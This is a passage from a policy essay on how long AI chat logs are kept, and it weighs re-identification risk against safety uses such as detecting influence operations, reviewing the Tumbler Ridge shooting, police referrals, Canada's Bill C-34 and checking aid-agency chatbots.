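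AURA also comes with no guarantee against better models, and an adversary who copies a cleaned file today can try again with next year's model. Before any redaction, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the speakers in the 143 interviews that Wen and Li used to test redaction. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest setting.

### Locked rooms and contracts

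Zaman and Garimella want anyone who holds chat logs to limit who can read them, because cleaned text can still identify people. Researchers would work inside a secure system and sign agreements not to identify or profile anyone, and the data holder would keep testing what models could infer from the logs. Wen and Li follow part of this advice. They have not released their interviews or the answers, and they are designing a service that lets other researchers run tests without free access to the data.

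None of these studies measured how well secure systems or contracts work. A contract may deter a university, which has a reputation to lose, but it can't bind a thief or stop a court order. It is also hard to enforce, since a researcher with a copy of the file could identify someone in four minutes without leaving a trace the agency could see. A system that blocks copying and web searches would be safer than a contract, though not perfect, because some models can recognise well-known people without the web. It would also make the data less useful to researchers who need to compare it with other sources.

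People should also know what removing names can and can't do before they agree to share their chats. When Tianshi Li told Anthropic about the scientists who had been identified, the company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

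An agency could tell Mariam more directly, "We will remove your name, but someone who knows your story may still recognise you." If she agrees, it could have several models try to identify the people in a sample of the cleaned chats before anyone outside the agency sees them, using a secure system so that the test doesn't create another leak. It should withhold any chat that a model can trace to a person, and set a deletion date for the cleaned copies as well as the originals.

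## What is lost when records are not kept?

An agency that deletes even its cleaned chats can't review them later. A filter that blocks harmful replies during the chat works without a saved record, but other uses fail if the record is deleted within a month. The table ranks the main uses by how long a record must last. The periods are estimates, except the one taken from the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

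| Use | How long the record has to last | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one harmful reply | Not at all | Software checks the reply during the chat |
| Reviewing a flagged message | Hours or days | Estimate; depends on how fast staff work |
| Spotting a pattern across one account | Days or weeks | Estimate; in one case OpenAI linked two requests about two weeks apart |
| Improving a model | A few weeks, for a sample only | Estimate; staff need time to read the sample and write tests from it |
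| Tracing a network of accounts | Months | Estimate; tips from other companies can arrive late |
| Reconstructing an incident | Until somebody discovers it | About eight months in the Tumbler Ridge shooting |

An operator could cover most of this by keeping flagged chats and a small sample and deleting the rest. Networks and incidents are harder to cover this way because nobody knows beforehand which chats will matter. If the filters missed those chats, the operator will have no records to examine.

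### What a persecutor told ChatGPT

The best public evidence that monitoring can help dissidents comes from the chats of someone who was working against them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

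The same user wanted help with other reports on what they called "cyber special operations", most of them against Chinese dissidents and other critics of the Communist Party. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics and 300 operators in one province. Some of the tactics were crude online abuse. In another, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if they were authentic. Operators also posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

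OpenAI compared these claims with what anyone could find on the internet, which gives a fair idea of how much the chats added.

| What the user described | What outsiders could see without the chats |
|---|---|
| A fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America's Chinese service reported the hoax in October 2023 |
| A website exposing personal details of over 20 dissidents | OpenAI had linked the site to a Chinese influence operation in May 2024 |
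| Thousands of complaints to X about the dissident Hui Bo, and dozens of lookalike accounts | X had restricted his account and the lookalikes were visible, but the complaints were not |
| A hashtag attacking Takaichi | A handful of posts that almost nobody had viewed |
| Officials posing as US immigration officers | Nothing that OpenAI could check |
| The arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet | Nothing that OpenAI could check |

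Outsiders already knew a good deal. In 2023 the US Justice Department had accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad through fake accounts and hacked livestreams. The chats showed that incidents which had looked separate were connected, and they included the Takaichi hashtag, which investigators could search for. No video that OpenAI found under the hashtag had more than four views, so an investigator who didn't know it would have been unlikely to come across it. Searching for it led to an X account that had spent several days in January insulting the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, and the rights group Safeguard Defenders.

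It is less clear whether any of this protected anybody. OpenAI banned the account, but ChatGPT's refusal had not depended on a stored record and had not stopped the campaign. The user also claimed that teams in the province had tried out Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where OpenAI can't see what they type. An official writing a status report also has good reason to exaggerate, and the user's own figures were modest. Of more than 50,000 posts by their unit on Western platforms, fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

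The most plausible benefit is the warning. A dissident in California who gets a threatening visit from "immigration" now has a reason to check who sent the visitors. The user also quoted an official who said operators had forged papers from a US county court to get a dissident's posts taken down, so a platform that receives such papers has a reason to call the court. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy for covert influence operations and transnational repression", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured whether the warning has helped the people it concerns.

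OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another covert network whose members were similarly careless. They had ChatGPT edit their work reports, and those reports revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

With a short retention period, OpenAI might still have discovered the campaign, but with less detail. The user sent status reports repeatedly, so an investigator who could see only the previous week's records would probably still have found one. But the investigator would not have seen the refused plan, which showed that the user had tried to design the campaign as well as write it up.

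Longer storage helps investigators when the first clue comes from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating an account that was writing pro-Russian articles for African news sites after a tip from Meta. If it had already deleted the account's chats, it could only have watched what the user did next. In a case linked to the Russian network Rybar, OpenAI matched six of the seven posts ChatGPT had written in one batch to six different X accounts. It could do this only because it still had the model's replies. The same search would find the author of an anonymous leaflet about police torture. OpenAI could limit that danger by searching only accounts it has already flagged, but it would then miss any network that its filters had not detected.

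An aid agency has much less reason to do this kind of work, because few officials will use an asylum bot to plan a smear campaign. But officials might pose as refugees to find out where people are hiding. To catch someone who asks for the addresses of five shelters in three days, the agency needs a count of address requests per phone number, kept for perhaps a week, but not the text of anyone's chat.

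### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged conversations that, according to the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's reviewers read the material, saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. She then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

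Those last details come from a letter to Canada's AI minister by Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy. OpenAI had the chats, its software flagged them and people read them, so a lack of records was not the problem. Keeping everyone else's conversations for longer would not have changed the decision in June. To catch the second account, OpenAI needed to recognise a returning banned user, which takes a list of identifiers such as phone numbers and devices, not anyone's conversations.

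The flagged chats could still have made a difference later. O'Leary (2026) wrote on 26 February that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under its newer criteria. She also wrote that the company had begun refining those criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If OpenAI had used the new criteria to review accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have called the police in time. Nobody can know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI could not have done such a review if it had deleted the flagged chats.

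Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said afterwards that OpenAI would review old flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this. Such a review would be a sensible use of old records, provided it covers only chats that reviewers have already judged serious.

Records also show what an operator knew. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that it had failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). If OpenAI had deleted the June chats, the province would have found it much harder to argue that they should have alarmed anyone. Similarly, if an aid agency's bot tells Mariam that she can't apply for asylum without a passport, and the host state deports her, the chat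 is her evidence against the agency. She may have cleared her own copy to hide it from her husband. An agency that deletes everything overnight removes the risk to her, but also the proof of its own mistake.

### Who gets reported to the police

According to the music site Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI said after the shooting that it had set a high bar for referrals because over-enforcement can distress people, for example when the police turn up at a user's door. OpenAI has since lowered the bar.

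Referrals seem to have become a major way for chats to reach the police. Constantin reported more than 200 referrals in a single quarter, while OpenAI counted 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the whole first half of 2026. The periods differ, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of a conversation it passes on, but it may now contact the police about its users more often than governments ask it for users' chats.

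The number of those people who were dangerous is unknown. OpenAI's transparency page gives no figure for referrals or for how many were false alarms. In an invented example, reviewers look at 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, 20 of which belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule that catches 12 of the 20 and refers 1% of the other 9,980 accounts produces 112 referrals. A looser rule that catches 18 and refers 5% of the other accounts produces 517. The looser rule finds six more attackers and sends the police to about 400 more people who would not have hurt anyone.

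Most people in a Canadian town would accept 400 needless police visits to stop six attackers. But a visit that would only embarrass a citizen can get an undocumented migrant deported. Mariam might well write, "If he finds me I will kill him." If a reviewer took that literally and reported it, the police would want to know who she is and how she entered the country.

False alarms can also expose more than the message that caused them. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father over photographs of his small son that a nurse had asked for. The police obtained a warrant for the contents of his Google account before they cleared him, the New York Times reported in 2022. He had nothing to fear from immigration officers or a foreign government, as a refugee or dissident might.

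Which police force receives a referral matters as much as how often referrals happen. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, but her letter and OpenAI's April statement on community safety both describe referrals to "law enforcement" in general. Neither names a country whose police the company would refuse to contact. A dissident who rages at a minister in a chat could look like a threat to life, and the police who receive the report might work for that minister. No referral is known to have delivered a refugee or dissident to the authority they feared, but such a case might leave no trace, since the person would probably never learn why the officers came.

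An aid agency can reduce this danger by keeping phone numbers out of what it sends to the model provider. The provider then can't name the user and would have to contact the agency, which could have a caseworker call Mariam before anybody calls the police. The agency has to settle that procedure in advance, because a provider that sees an imminent threat and gets no answer may give the police the agency's name.

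### The Canadian bill

Canada's politicians first considered making companies report threats. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre at McGill University, objected that mandatory reporting would require companies to search and disclose private chats on a large scale. It also argued that reporting takes effect only once harm is imminent, while safer design could prevent some of these situations.

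Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would not require chatbot companies to report anyone. If a user talks of suicide, self-harm or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service. That service must have a person available immediately, not just an automated reply, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). An operator could do this without keeping the chat. However, the bill would require social media companies to keep content that incites violence or terrorism for a year after they remove it.

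The interruption could still hurt the people it is supposed to help. A woman describing what she would like to do to her torturer would lose the conversation and get a telephone number, perhaps for a service whose staff don't speak her language. The bill may not apply to an aid agency's bot. The services it covers will depend on regulations not yet written, and it excludes private messaging features, which might include a bot on WhatsApp.

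Companies would also have to publish any criteria they have for passing chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which users can't find out now. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece hostile to the bill, predicts that companies will take the clause as encouragement to report more. This is plausible, because a company that publishes a high threshold for reporting and then doesn't report a user who later kills someone will have to defend that threshold in court, while few people will ever hear about the police visits that a low one causes.

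Parliament has not passed the bill. A committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), and the government has the votes to decide which succeed. British Columbia's attorney general has gone further, asking for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

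### Checking a bot without keeping its chats

Most aid agencies need to know whether their bot is giving people wrong advice. They can find out without an archive if staff check each answer before sending it, as in the International Rescue Committee's early pilots. These checks protect the person asking as well as those who ask later.

Checking every answer also takes a lot of time. If Mariam's agency gets 50,000 Arabic chats a year, each with one answer that takes three minutes to check, the work comes to 2,500 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. At the pilots' rate of one substandard answer in four, 12,500 would need correcting. An agency that can pay for this hardly needs records to find errors, but one that lets the bot answer people directly has to find them some other way.

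| Substitute for a full log | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who donate a chat | Real questions in people's own words | The most frightened users |
| Invented test cases | Dangers that lawyers and former refugees already know about | Surprises, and conversations that go wrong slowly |
| Expert review before sending | Errors in the answer, in time to correct them | Whether the user understood it |
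| A random sample, deleted after a week | Common errors, including surprising ones | Rare errors, and who received them |

Invented cases are the safest substitute for real chats because they expose nobody, but they can make a bot look better than it is, as Anthropic found in its tests on conversations about suicide. An agency could base invented cases on the structure of real conversations without including the people involved. For example, someone who has read a real chat in which the bot misunderstood a user three times in a row can write a fictional chat in which the bot makes the same mistakes.

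Reviewing a random sample of chats and then deleting it works well for large language groups. Suppose the bot makes one dangerous mistake in one chat in 500. A reviewer who reads 100 random Arabic chats a week has a 95% chance of seeing the mistake within about 15 weeks. If there are only 400 Tigrinya chats a year, she could read them all and have just a 55% chance of seeing it that year. Keeping the chats would not help much, because there are too few of them. The agency would do better to pay Tigrinya speakers to write and ask test questions.

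No sample of chats can replace the ability to go back through all of them. If a reviewer learns in June that the bot has been giving the wrong asylum deadline since March, an agency with a log can search for everyone who asked about deadlines and send them a correction while some of them still have time. An agency that deletes chats after a week can fix the bot but can't reach most of the people who got the wrong deadline. For someone about to miss a deadline, this may be the most serious consequence of deletion.

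The agency could reduce this loss by having the bot ask, "Do you want us to message you if this information changes?" and keeping only the phone number and topic for those who say yes. That is still a list of people interested in asylum, so the agency should delete it once the deadlines have passed and word any correction so that it means little to a husband or border guard who reads it. For people who say no, the agency could post corrections on a public page.

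### Measuring the cost of deletion

We would learn very little about what is lost by comparing existing services. Vera House erases a chat after five minutes of silence and Crisis Text Line has kept its conversations for research, but they also differ in their staff, funding and the people who contact them. Counting the errors in each service's log would be worse, because a service without a log would appear to make none.

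A large aid agency could test whether its chatbots give dangerous answers more often when chats are deleted. It would randomly assign half of its country bots to keep chats for 30 days and half to delete them overnight, and give both groups the same number of hours for review. Testers posing as users would then send the same questions to every bot, and lawyers who didn't know which bot had answered would mark the replies. If the bots that delete chats gave dangerous answers 4% of the time and the others 2%, about 1,100 questions to each group would usually be enough to show the difference. The agency would need more questions if mistakes cluster in particular countries, which they probably do because asylum rules differ between countries.

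The agency should also record how many days each bot takes to give the right answer after a rule changes. It could ask users who agree to a short survey whether they held anything back. If people tell more to the bots that delete chats, those bots may give better advice even though their builders learn less from each chat.

Only the AI companies can measure how much short retention would hinder their safety teams. Anthropic could publish how many attacks its staff found only because it had stored 30 days of requests, and how many days separated the requests that revealed each attack. OpenAI could record, for each police referral, the age of the oldest message its reviewers needed and whether the police found a real danger. If nearly all the justified referrals needed only messages less than a week old, OpenAI could delete unflagged chats after a week and still catch all but a very few of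 these cases.
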